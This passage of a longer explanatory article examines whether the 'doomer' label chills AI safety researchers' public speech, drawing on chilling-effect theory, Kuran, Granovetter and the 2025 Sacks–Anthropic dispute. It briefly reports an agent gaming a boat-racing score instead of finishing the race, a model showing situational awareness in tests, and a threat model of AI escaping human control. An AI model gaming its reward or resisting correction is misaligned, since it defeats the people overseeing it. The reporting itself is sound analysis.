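# How the "doomer" label affects what AI safety researchers say in public

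## AI safety researchers and the "doomer" label before October 2025

AI safety researchers study how advanced artificial intelligence could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Some think it could cause human extinction. Opponents call such people "doomers", a mostly hostile name for someone who thinks advanced AI may well cause a catastrophe. Since 2024, politicians, investors and some AI executives have used the label to dismiss the researchers' warnings. The label may have made these researchers say less in public, or say it more mildly, but their silence alone would not show that. A researcher may also hold back because of an employer's rules or the threat of a lawsuit, may think mild words persuade better, or may be less worried than the critics suppose.

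People called "doomers" work in very different kinds of organizations. Some work at frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Others are academics, such as Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who won the Nobel Prize in physics for his part in developing deep learning. Still others, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), work for nonprofits. Critics also apply the label to whole companies, especially Anthropic, even though it builds frontier models itself.

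They share a worry that people could lose control of advanced AI. Several companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do whatever a person can. Such a system might help to design its own successors until they far exceeded human abilities. If their goals differed from ours, nobody could reliably correct them or switch them off. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), proponents of this view want action in advance because they think a superintelligent system would respond too quickly and cleverly for anyone to deal with it afterwards.

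Researchers often express their worry as a p(doom), the probability they give to AI causing human extinction or a comparable disaster. These estimates vary, as do the conditions attached to them. According to The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington*, Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, gave 15 per cent in late 2023. The safety researcher Paul Christiano gave about 50 per cent, conditional on AI systems having already reached human level. Wallace-Wells (2025), in *We’re already living in the post-A.I. future*, cited a 2023 survey in which a third to a half of top AI researchers put the chance of extinction or something equally bad at 10 per cent or more.

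No particular p(doom) makes someone a doomer, so the label can be applied to modest claims as well as extreme ones. Fortune (2026) described the "doomer mindset" as the view that unconstrained AI will eventually be a net negative for humanity, which could include people who have never thought about extinction. In 2025 the hosts of the *All-In* podcast used "doomer" for stories that blamed layoffs on AI. One of the hosts was David Sacks, a venture capitalist and at that time the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency.

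In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with Hinton and Bengio, signed a one-sentence statement from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. It began, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". At that point, the industry's leaders could talk about extinction publicly under their own names.

### What the word accuses people of

Calling someone a "doomer" implies that their forecasts have failed, that they profit from the alarm they raise, and that a few rich donors pay for it.

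Sacks made the case about forecasts most fully in a post on X that opened "The Doomer narratives were wrong". Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) dates the post to Saturday 9 August 2025, and Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces it in full. Sacks wrote that doomers had predicted a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model would use its intelligence to improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become a "godlike superintelligence". If that were happening, he argued, the gap between the leading model and the rest should be growing. He saw the reverse, with the best models scoring similarly on benchmarks, companies overtaking one another with each release, and models specialising in different things. He added that models remained "at zero in terms of setting their own objective function", so people still had to prompt them and check the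 results.

This argument counts against anyone who expected one laboratory to have pulled away by mid-2025. It counts for less against the wider worry, because a crowded field is also what one would expect before a take-off begins, and several companies with equally good models could each go on to build something they cannot control. Sacks acknowledged that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change".

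Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, went further in his own post, calling the notion of imminent AGI "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". The mood in the industry helped his case. OpenAI had just released GPT-5 to widespread disappointment. Goldman (2025) reported in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift* that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had been eager to say at the start of the year that AGI was close, now called the term not useful. The blogger Zvi (2025) answered Krishnan on 9 September in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI*. He thought the claim was reasonable if "imminent" meant within six months or perhaps a year, but plainly wrong over the several years that matter to policy, since GPT-5 had a bad launch but was in line with the existing trend. He compared Krishnan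 to someone who hears a warning of great-power war in 1906 and declares it refuted in 1911.

Zvi conceded one clear miss. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months; Zvi put the actual share at about 40 per cent. This supports the charge of failed forecasting better than anything in Sacks's post, because the prediction had a date and a number. But it concerned how fast programmers would adopt a tool, which has little bearing on whether AI could escape human control. The administration also became less confident in 2026. After Anthropic's Mythos model proved good at finding ways to attack software, officials began discussing government review of new models before release, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

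Some academics have criticized warnings about superintelligence. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) examined two publications from that year, the scenario "AI 2027" and Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and read both as asserting that superintelligence will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. Thelot treats the warnings as the latest version of a very old apocalyptic story, more interesting as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties" than as a guide to policy. Such anxieties might explain why people find the story gripping, but they don't determine whether it is false.

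Critics question the motives of people who warn about AI because some of them also sell it. Saying that a product might end the world makes it sound powerful, and safety rules may burden small competitors more than large ones. On *All-In* in mid-2025, the hosts remarked that Anthropic's warnings tended to coincide with key moments in its fundraising. People with no sympathy for Sacks share the suspicion. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compared AI companies with the cigarette makers who met in New York in 1953 and decided to call for more research. He argued that the tobacco companies sowed doubt about harm, while "Big AI" "floods the zone with potential future risks". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that the doomer campaign has made AI companies "far more powerful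 than they deserve to be", whatever its members intended.

The charge has some force against a company that raises money on the strength of its technology, but much less against a professor, or against nonprofit staff who want AI development halted and would then have nothing to sell. Accusers have interests too. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate*, noted that Sacks's investment firm moved to divest its stakes in Meta and xAI when he began advising the White House.

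The accusation about donors is the best documented, and it rests largely on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture who has mapped hundreds of groups concerned with AI risk. She first put the funding at half a billion dollars. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that her figure had risen to more than $1 billion by November 2025. She says much of it came from a small group of donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money. They included the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, Vitalik Buterin of Ethereum and Sam Bankman-Fried, who was later convicted of fraud. The largest donor by far was Moskovitz's foundation, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which gave $336 million to AI safety research, according to AlgorithmWatch. Weiss-Blatt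 concluded that the "inflated ecosystem" is "a top down one" with no real grassroots.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Moskovitz and Tallinn were also early investors in Anthropic. Critics can therefore combine the two accusations and say that the donors who fund warnings about AI own part of a company that could gain from regulation. Anthropic responds that good governance requires more scrutiny of every AI company, including itself.

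Sacks drew a much larger conclusion from Weiss-Blatt's research. In the November post that Roytburg covered, he blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" and its "propaganda money" for the American public's distrust of AI, and cited polls in which 83 per cent of Chinese respondents, but only 39 per cent of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in many other ways, including press freedom, so the gap does not show how much a handful of donors influenced opinion. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs. If donors had manufactured public opinion, it would probably reflect the concerns they paid to promote. Adelstein also said that rich people agreeing that a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it". A spokesperson for Open Philanthropy called its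 work nonpartisan and said that AI could speed up science, economic growth and the spread of knowledge but also posed "some unprecedented risks".

### How the name became a political accusation

People dismissed fears of an AI takeover before the issue became political. Asked in 2016 whether such fears were valid or hysterical, Mark Zuckerberg answered "more hysterical". By early 2024, critics were using the word "doomer" in arguments about who should work for the government. That March, The Daily Beast attacked Christiano's expected appointment to the new US AI Safety Institute, introducing him as a "leading AI doomer" who saw a "50/50" chance of AI wiping out humanity. The condition he had attached to that estimate appeared only in a social media post embedded in the article. The article also criticized Edouard Harris, co-author of a report on AI risk for the State Department, for having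 spent years on the forum LessWrong and once collaborated with MIRI. Christiano got the job the following month. Still, the article showed that a p(doom) given in an interview might be used years later as an argument against hiring the person who gave it.

In California the dispute was over SB 1047, State Senator Scott Wiener's bill to place safety duties on developers of the largest models. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored it, so investors and open-model developers who opposed the bill could attack it as a doomer project as well as a burdensome rule. Anthropic asked for changes and got many of them, but did not endorse the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. His stated objection was that the bill selected models by size and cost regardless of use, and he agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, so the veto should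 not be attributed to the label.

Under the second Trump administration, government officials made the accusation. According to Platformer, Vice President JD Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025 that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", and suggested that companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush their competitors. Sacks used harsher language. In mid-2025, when Barack Obama shared an article about AI and jobs, Sacks warned Republicans of an "AI Existential Risk Industrial Complex", a phrase he shortened months later to "Doomer Industrial Complex".

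In June 2025 he also applied the word to supporters of limits on chip exports to China. He wrote that doomers had claimed China would slow its AI development if the United States did, that they had been "profoundly wrong", and that they were now trying to "rebrand" as China hawks. The United States never slowed down, so nobody has tested whether China would have done the same. The accusation of rebranding shows that an official could use the word to treat a position on trade and national security as a disguise for a belief about extinction.

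### How the people it describes responded

For MIT Technology Review's December 2025 package on AI hype, the journalist Garrison Lovely interviewed 20 people who study or advocate AI safety and asked whether the year's setbacks had changed their minds. He wrote in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* that many of them would rather be called advocates for AI safety than doomsayers, although he used "doomer" for them throughout. Marcus, who was not in their camp, also declines the label while asking for much more work on safety. People can refuse the label without softening their views, and Lovely's interviewees had changed theirs little. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of "AI 2027", called the posts by Sacks and Krishnan "deranged and/or dishonest".

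Most of the people Lovely spoke to said that, over the year, they had come to expect dangerous systems slightly later. "Thank God we have more time," said the researcher Jeffrey Ladish. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said that experts had once thought AGI was many decades away and now mostly expected it in somewhere between a few years and 20 years. Even a 30-year horizon, she said, would justify having many people work on the problem. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Obsolete that the case "isn't about imminence".

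Russell's reply fairly represents his own argument, but it is a less fair account of what some of his allies had been saying. In August 2025 Soares said "we've run out of time" to put adequate safeguards in place, and Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said "we're two years away from something we could lose control over". Twelve days after Sacks declared the doomers wrong, Wong (2025) reported in *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* that the movement's voices were "more panicked—and harder to dismiss".

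The best-known figures were still speaking publicly at the end of 2025, but they are also the people a hostile label can hurt least. Lovely interviewed some of the movement's most prominent members, several of whom had major prizes or secure posts. Those interviews would not have included junior employees who had decided it was wiser to say nothing.

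## How a label can make people say less

If a White House official calls a researcher a doomer for a warning about AI, the researcher is still free to repeat it. If the researcher keeps quiet or says something milder, the label may have had a chilling effect, which means that people withhold or soften lawful speech because they fear the consequences. The term "chilling effect" comes from American law, where it usually concerns fear of the state. A label works mainly through other people's opinions, so explaining its effect also requires ideas from economics and sociology.

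### Fear of punishment and fear of standing out

The word "chill" entered First Amendment law in a 1952 case about college teachers. The Supreme Court struck down a loyalty oath that Oklahoma required of its state employees, and Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote separately that such an oath would chill the free thinking teachers ought to practise. Schauer (1978), in *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment*, later developed the idea into a theory. He argues that something chills an activity if it deters people from taking part, and that the deterrent the law recognizes is "the fear of punishment". In this theory, speakers weigh the possible penalty against what they could gain, and say nothing if the penalty is greater.

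Because the word "doomer" carries no legal penalty, Penney's account in *Understanding Chilling Effects* (2022) suits it better than Schauer's. Penney called the conventional theory "narrow and empirically weak" because it leaves out social conformity. He argued that when people are unsure how others will react, they look for the norm that applies and follow it. Sometimes they say nothing, but more often they speak in a more conforming way. One would therefore look for warnings that researchers never gave, as on Schauer's account, but also for warnings they changed, for instance from extinction to fraud or job losses.

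The norm also depends on the audience. A researcher may feel pressure to sound more alarmed than she is among colleagues who expect catastrophe, and less alarmed than she is in a senator's office. If her statements differ, the milder one isn't necessarily the less sincere.

Some evidence suggests that Americans fear social consequences at least as much as official ones. AEI's *Fear of Speaking Out Online* describes an August 2025 survey for the Freedom Forum in which 65 per cent of Americans said they were afraid to speak freely. The most common reasons were fear of violence (42 per cent), tension with family and friends (37 per cent) and how others would perceive them (33 per cent). In a separate question, 27 per cent said fear of government punishment or retaliation put them off certain actions. The survey asked members of the public about speech in general, and the two questions differed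 too much for an exact ranking of the percentages.

Academics sometimes face more than disapproval. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* summarizes a national survey of US faculty in which 4 to 11 per cent had been disciplined, or threatened with discipline, over their teaching or research. But for most people in most jobs, a bad name is more likely to lead colleagues, funders or officials to stop returning their calls.

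### Hidden views

Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, used the term preference falsification for going further than keeping quiet about a view and stating a different one. Kuran, an economist, wanted to explain why the Iranian Revolution had surprised nearly everyone. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah left Iran, the CIA concluded in a study that his position was very secure. In the spring of 1978, even Ayatollah Khomeini, who was publicly predicting that the monarchy was about to fall, told close associates that the Shah would survive. Kuran argued that people who disliked the government hid their dislike for as long as the opposition looked weak, which kept it looking weak.

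His model gives each person two reasons for choosing what to say. Call the person's private view x, the one she would reveal in a secret ballot, and her public view y. What she gets from stating y is

V(y | x) = R(y) + N(y | x)

where R is the reputation that y earns her and N is the satisfaction of integrity, which shrinks as y moves away from x. She falsifies her view when the gain in reputation exceeds the loss of integrity. The people with the strongest private views therefore hold out longest, as some of the Shah's supporters did, at great risk, even after he had gone.

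Kuran wrote about political preferences, but the distinction also applies to beliefs about risk. Suppose a researcher privately puts the chance of extinction at 30 per cent. She could talk to a senator only about cyberattacks, which also worry her, and leave out extinction without saying anything untrue. Telling him that extinction is science fiction would falsify her view. Leaving things out compromises her integrity much less, so it is probably much more common.

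In the 1970s, the German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed a theory called the spiral of silence. According to the theory, people fear isolation and watch which opinions are gaining support. Those who feel outnumbered say less, which makes their side look smaller than it is and discourages others who agree with them.

Later tests found that the effect exists but is usually small. *The “Spiral of Silence” Revisited* (2018) combined 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants and found a correlation of 0.10 between how people perceived the climate of opinion and whether they expressed their own opinions, or about 1 per cent of the variation in who speaks. The effect was no weaker online than offline. It was largest, at 0.34 or about 12 per cent, when people talked with family, friends or neighbours about issues that touched their own lives. Most studies in this field had measured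 people only once, although the theory describes a change over time. Matthes, in *Observing the „spiral“ in the spiral of silence*, used three waves of survey data on unemployment to compare changes in the opinion climate with changes in expression, and his results supported that part of the theory.

If AI researchers resemble these participants, a hostile post by a stranger should matter less to them than the opinions of people they know. It is also unclear which side feels outnumbered. The polls that Sacks cited found widespread doubt about AI among Americans, so many members of the public would agree with someone who warns about it, though few people in a particular company or congressional office may.

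### When a blunt warning stops being worth it

A simple rule can bring these pressures together. Let v be what a researcher gains if her audience takes a warning seriously, and r the chance that it does. Let p be the chance that critics label her a doomer for it, and c what the label would cost her. She speaks when

v × r > p × c

and if more than one version of the warning passes, she chooses the one with the largest difference between the two sides. Silence nets zero.

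The following numbers are invented. The blunt warning might be that AI could kill everyone, and the mild one that AI models need better testing.

| | v | r | p | c | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild warning | 20 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 100 | 5 |
| Blunt warning, before any attacks | 100 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 100 | 10 |
| Blunt warning, if attacks double p | 100 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 100 | −10 |
| Blunt warning, if attacks cut r instead | 100 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 100 | −10 |

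Before the attacks, the researcher gives the blunt warning because it nets 10 and the mild one nets 5. Once critics go after people who talk about extinction, p doubles for the blunt warning, which then nets minus 10. The mild warning still nets 5, so she gives that one rather than staying silent. She would have switched once p passed 0.25, even though the blunt warning would still have been better than silence at that point. Counting only how often she speaks would not reveal this change.

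Attacks can have the same result without frightening her. If they persuade officials that anyone who mentions extinction is a crank, r falls for the blunt warning, and below 0.25 the mild one again does better. She then changes her message because she expects the milder one to persuade more people. That is strategic moderation rather than fear, but the label still caused it. A chilling effect and strategic moderation therefore differ in motive, and a researcher who says "I toned it down because it works better" may still be describing an effect of the attacks. It's also possible that the milder message would have worked better even if nobody had ever used the word "doomer".

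Unlike raising p, raising c, the harm from the label, also discourages mild warnings. With p back at its original values and c at 300, the blunt warning has a net value of minus 30 and the mild one minus 5, so the researcher says nothing. For a professor with tenure and a major prize, c might be only 10. Even with p at 0.4, the blunt warning then has a net value of 26 and the mild one 9.5, so attacks give the professor no reason to change. Under this rule, the best-known figures would stay blunt, as they did in late 2025, whether or not their junior colleagues had gone quiet.

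The rule leaves out Kuran's integrity term. Someone who would be ashamed of keeping quiet may give a blunt warning even if it scores minus 10 under the rule. The rule also counts only the damage from a public attack, though an attack may bring a researcher interviews and allies, and so raise r. Finally, people need some idea of p and c to apply the rule, but most have seen only a few cases, probably the most dramatic ones.

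### How one speaker can bring out others

How much a label harms someone depends on how many people share it, because critics who can dismiss one employee warning of extinction as a crank would have to answer a faction of fifty. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) modeled decisions that depend in this way on what other people do. He defined a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does, which is the point where the perceived benefits of acting begin to outweigh the perceived drawbacks. His main example was a riot, but he meant the model to apply to any choice between two options, including whether to strike. He expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds for striking than teachers with it.

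If the penalty c falls as others speak, the decision rule gives each researcher a threshold, the number of colleagues who must give a blunt warning before she will. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that c starts at 100 and drops by 10 for each colleague who has already given one. Before the attacks, the researcher in the table is willing to go first, so her threshold is zero. After the attacks double p, her threshold is five, though her beliefs about AI haven't changed. With four colleagues ahead of her, c is 60, and the blunt warning nets 6 against 7 for the mild one. With five, c is 50, and the blunt warning nets 10 against 7.5.

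Suppose ten researchers will each speak once a certain number of the others have, and their thresholds run from 0 to 9. The one with threshold 0 speaks first, which is enough for the one with threshold 1, and so on until all ten have spoken. If attacks make each researcher only slightly more cautious, raising every threshold by one, nobody is willing to start and all ten stay silent.

An outsider who speaks regardless of how many others have spoken can end this silence. The researcher with threshold 1 then speaks, followed by the researcher with threshold 2, and so on up to the last researcher, who needs ten others to have spoken and now has nine colleagues and the outsider. Someone who has just left a company can be that outsider, as an Anthropic researcher who resigned in September 2026 may have been.

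In Granovetter's own example, 100 people in a square have thresholds from 0 to 99, and all of them end up rioting. He then replaced the person whose threshold was 1 with a second person whose threshold was 2. The instigator still breaks a window, but nobody has a threshold of 1, so nobody joins in. He suggested that newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among "solid citizens" in the second, although 99 of the 100 people were the same. Macy and Evtushenko observe in a later revision of the model that the outcome depends on how interest in acting is distributed across the group rather than on its average level.

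In general terms, let F(s) be the share of the group whose thresholds are no higher than s. If a share s(t) has spoken by time t, then

s(t + 1) = F(s(t))

and the process stops when s = F(s). With the ten researchers after the attacks, F(0) = 0, so silence lasts until something outside the group disturbs it.

So neither silence nor a sudden wave of warnings reliably shows what people privately think. Ten quiet researchers may see no danger, or they may all be worried and waiting for somebody else to speak first. Kuran reached a similar conclusion about revolutions, which look inevitable afterwards because people start to reveal conflicts they had kept hidden. But in the simple model, everyone can see everyone else and every speaker has equal influence. In practice, a statement by Hinton probably reduces a young researcher's risk in speaking out more than one by an intern does, and a researcher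 who sees only Nobel laureates speaking bluntly may conclude that bluntness is safe only for them.

### Scientists under political attack

For *The Chilling Effect* (2008), the sociologist Joanna Kempner asked scientists how they had responded to a political attack on their research. They had grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research. In July 2003 Patrick Toomey, a Republican congressman, proposed withdrawing money from five NIH grants, four of them for studies of sexual behaviour, and asked "who thinks up this stuff?" His amendment failed by two votes. That October, Republicans at a congressional hearing questioned the NIH's director about ten grants, including Toomey's five. A committee staffer then mistakenly sent the NIH a different list, of more than 250 grants held by 157 researchers. A conservative Christian lobbying group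 later said it had compiled that list. The NIH reviewed every grant on it, defended them all and withdrew no funding.

Two to three years later, Kempner interviewed 30 of the researchers and then surveyed all 162 people whom the controversy had touched, 82 of whom replied. Of these, 51 per cent said they now removed "red flag" words such as "gay", "AIDS" or "needle-exchange" from the titles and abstracts of their grant applications. "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'," one wrote. Another 24 per cent changed the studies themselves. Seven per cent had made studies less sensitive, for example by studying married heterosexual couples instead of single people with minority sexual preferences, and 17 per cent had dropped studies or decided not to renew them. In the paper's abstract, this is described less precisely as a quarter of the sample eliminating whole topics. Four people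 changed jobs or left the country because of the controversy, and one of them gave up academic research.

Only 34 per cent of respondents agreed that the controversy made them personally less likely to get NIH money, although 55 per cent thought the NIH had become less likely to fund research on sexual behaviour. Kempner's explanation was that they believed they could carry on with much the same work if they chose their words carefully. Their approach resembles that of the researcher in the table, who uses milder language and keeps talking.

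The attack also made some researchers more determined. Ten per cent said they felt pride on learning that they were on the list, and another 37 per cent felt pride mixed with anxiety and anger. Several called being listed a badge of honour and said it made them keener to finish the research. Even so, members of this group also censored themselves, so a researcher can speak defiantly about an attack and still delete the word that provoked it. Tenure and seniority did not predict who was defiant and who was cautious, although Kempner thought her sample might be too small to show a difference.

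She cautioned that the results could not demonstrate that the controversy caused the self-censorship. Respondents were recalling decisions from years before, after other grants had come and gone, and they may have differed from those who did not reply. Three people refused to take part because they feared that someone might subpoena the data, while eight were openly enthusiastic. About 42 respondents had changed their wording. If none of the 80 people who didn't reply had done so, the share among all 162 would be 26 per cent, and if all of them had, it would be 75 per cent. Even 26 per cent is substantial for a controversy in which nobody lost a grant. The study also covered only scientists successful enough to have won NIH grants, so it left out students who chose a different subject.

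Those scientists depended on one funder, and the politicians who oversaw it were the ones attacking them. An academic who wants a federal grant for work on AI safety is in a similar position, but being called a "doomer" may hardly affect the funding of someone at a nonprofit whose donors share her fears. Anyone repeating Kempner's study with AI safety researchers would also have trouble deciding whom to ask, since critics have applied the word to a loosely defined camp rather than to 162 named grant-holders. They would need to reach junior staff and people who had left the field, and to ask about public statements as well as research topics.

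### What would count as evidence

A convincing case that the label led someone to stay silent or soften their public statements would need to show that their private view differs from their public one, that their public statements changed after an attack, that they give the attack as a reason, and that other causes do not explain the change as well.

Private views are hard to find out, and comparing them with public statements can mislead when the two answer different questions. Christiano's estimate was conditional, so a lower unconditional figure from him elsewhere would not have been a retreat. Asking people directly whether they pretend also has problems. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* reports that researchers interviewed 1,452 students at Northwestern and the University of Michigan, and that 88 per cent admitted having pretended to hold more progressive views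 than they did. But the students were asked whether they had *ever* done this, so a single instance was enough for a yes, and they were asked about pretence in only one direction. Confidential interviews, leaked messages and what people say after leaving a job are better evidence when they address the same claim as the public statement.

A change after an attack is easier to document because speeches, testimony and posts have dates. A comparison of statements from before and after the attack should cover wording as well as how much a researcher says, since Penney's theory and Kempner's results both suggest that most of the change will be in wording. If a researcher already spoke mildly before anyone attacked her, the attack can't explain why she started, although it might explain why she continued.

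The speaker's own account is the most direct evidence of motive. Kempner relied on it, counting a change as self-censorship only if the scientist attributed it to the controversy. But people can misremember their motives or misrepresent them. Someone who was afraid may say they were being strategic because it sounds better, and someone who has since become outspoken may exaggerate how intimidated they used to be.

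Besides employers' rules, legal threats and deliberate strategy, a change of mind could also explain why researchers say less. If some of the safety advocates Lovely interviewed sounded calmer in 2025, they may have become less worried. Ideally, a study would separate the label's effect from these other causes by comparing researchers whom critics attacked with researchers they left alone who did similar work under the same employer's rules.

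## David Sacks and Anthropic, October 2025

In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of frightening people to win regulation that would benefit it. He was then President Trump's adviser on AI, or "AI czar", and Anthropic had government contracts it could lose. Both sides argued mostly in public, so one can compare what the company said before the accusation with what it said in the months after.

The accusation challenged Anthropic's stated purpose. According to Newsio (2025), the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI in late 2020 to start a company that would build safer AI. By October 2025 investors valued it at $183 billion, second only to OpenAI among private AI companies in the United States.

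### Earlier disagreements

Sacks had made a milder version of the argument on an episode of *All-In* in May 2025. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), which firmly takes his side, quotes him as saying that Anthropic's announcements showed "a pattern of trying to grab headlines by making the most sensationalist version" of what might be a legitimate concern. He cited the company's warnings about biological weapons as an example. He agreed that people could reasonably worry about mass unemployment or a superintelligence beyond human control, but said that Anthropic was hyping these dangers "to a level that there's simply no evidence for" and that he suspected "an agenda".

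Another example was Amodei's prediction that AI could displace up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, as Storyboard18's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei flags civilisational risks from rapid AI advances* later summarized it. Sacks paraphrased this as "something like 50% of white collar jobs", which was more sensational because it left out "entry-level".

Over the summer the two sides also disagreed about who should regulate AI. The White House supported a proposal to stop states from regulating it for ten years. Anthropic opposed this, and the Senate removed the proposal from a larger bill by 99 votes to 1. In July the company welcomed much of Trump's AI Action Plan but asked for strict controls on chip exports and for transparency standards. On 8 September it endorsed SB 53, a California bill that requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety protocols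 and protects whistleblowers. No other major AI company endorsed the bill, which Newsom signed at the end of the month.

### Clark's essay

Jack Clark, a former technology journalist, co-founded Anthropic and ran its policy work. That autumn he gave a talk at the Curve, an AI conference in Berkeley, and on 13 October he published the text in his newsletter as *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025). He compared humanity to a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom, then turns on the light and finds clothes on a chair. With AI, he wrote, we turn on the light and find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He added that some people were spending "tremendous amounts of money" to persuade the public otherwise.

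Clark backed the imagery with a fairly specific argument. For a decade he had watched AI systems gain new abilities as companies trained them with more computing power, and he saw no technical obstacle ahead. He argued that developers don't fully understand these systems because they grow them more than they design them. As an example, he used a boat-racing video game that he and Amodei had written about at OpenAI in 2016. An AI agent that was supposed to maximize its score drove in circles to hit the same high-score barrel instead of finishing the race, crashing and setting itself on fire each time. Clark thought a language model trained to be "helpful" posed the same problem, because the reward only approximates what its developers want.

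Clark also pointed to two recent changes. In tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released the month before, Anthropic found more signs of "situational awareness", meaning that the model sometimes behaved as though it knew it was an AI tool. AI systems were also starting to write parts of the software that companies would use to build the next ones. Clark stressed that this was not yet "self-improving AI", and that his policy views did not depend on whether the systems were conscious.

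Clark wrote that he was "deeply afraid", but he did not predict extinction or give a p(doom). He called himself "a true technology optimist", which he defined as someone who thinks AGI is possible, will be powerful and may be close. By that definition, most people whom critics call doomers are optimists too. Clark was also optimistic in the more usual sense, since he thought people could make AI safe, though he said success wasn't certain.

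Clark also said in the essay that it was time "to be clear about what I think" and that everyone at the conference should probably be more honest about their feelings. He wanted people in AI to tell "far more people" outside such gatherings what worried them, and then to listen to the answers. He wrote that the public should force companies like his to release data on jobs, child safety and misaligned systems. His remark that "a public crisis gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things" could have encouraged a suspicious reader.

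Some coverage made the essay sound blunter than it was. eWeek's *White House and Anthropic Clash Over AI Regulation* (2025) quoted Clark as writing in the essay that many people are "pretending that AI cannot threaten humanity", but he had not written those words.

### The argument from 14 to 20 October

On Tuesday 14 October, Sacks responded to Clark on X that "Anthropic is running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, also quoted his claim that the company was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". In the post, Sacks made the accusation about motives that usually comes with the word "doomer", though he did not use the word. He did not address Clark's reasons for being afraid.

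Clark's replies were conciliatory. On X he wrote that working with start-ups had changed Anthropic's views on regulation and shown it the "importance for a federal standard", according to Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI*. In an interview with Bloomberg he called the attack "perplexing". The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* quotes him describing Anthropic as "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas. He said that where Anthropic had "a slightly different view", it expressed it in a "substantive, fact-forward way", and he found it "very bizarre" that others were not doing the same. He seems to have thought other companies were holding back their views, though as a competitor he was not a neutral judge.

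On Monday Clark had written in an essay that he was deeply afraid, and within days he was emphasizing in an interview how much he and the White House agreed on. His tone had clearly changed, but so had the subject, from what AI might do to Anthropic's relations with the government. He did not withdraw anything in the essay, and a person can be frightened of AI and still agree with most of the administration's AI policy.

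On Wednesday 15 October, Bloomberg columnist Lee (2025) defended Anthropic in *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*, writing that Sacks's post had intensified a frustration that had been building for months. Sacks replied on Thursday that "nothing could be further from the truth", citing the White House's recent approval of Anthropic's Claude for use across the government. He said Anthropic had chosen "to position itself consistently as a foe of the Trump administration" and should not "whine to the media" about being a target when officials had only expressed "a policy disagreement".

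Sacks was now describing Anthropic's warnings as part of a partisan campaign. Newsio lists the evidence he offered. Amodei had supported Kamala Harris in the 2024 election and compared Trump to a "feudal warlord". Anthropic had published articles opposing the ban on state laws and parts of the administration's policy on chip exports and the Middle East, and had hired senior officials from the Biden administration. Some of this was ordinary policy argument, and none of it concerned whether AI was dangerous.

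Other people joined in that week, during a separate row over OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofit groups. Krishnan accused an "AI safety industrial complex" of trying to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country" through California. The investor Keith Rabois wrote that if Anthropic believed its own safety rhetoric, it could shut down and lobby afterwards.

On Monday 20 October Reid Hoffman, co-founder of LinkedIn and a major Democratic donor, called Anthropic "one of the good guys". Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, noted that Hoffman's investment firm, Greylock, had put money into Anthropic. His support probably made the partisan accusation easier to believe. Sacks called him "the leading funder of lawfare and dirty tricks against President Trump", and Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, replied "Indeed". Sacks then said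 the real issue was Anthropic's agenda "to backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations through Blue states like California", according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*.

Until then, Clark had done most of the talking for Anthropic. The company gave no comment to CNBC and no on-the-record statement to Gizmodo.

### The regulatory-capture argument

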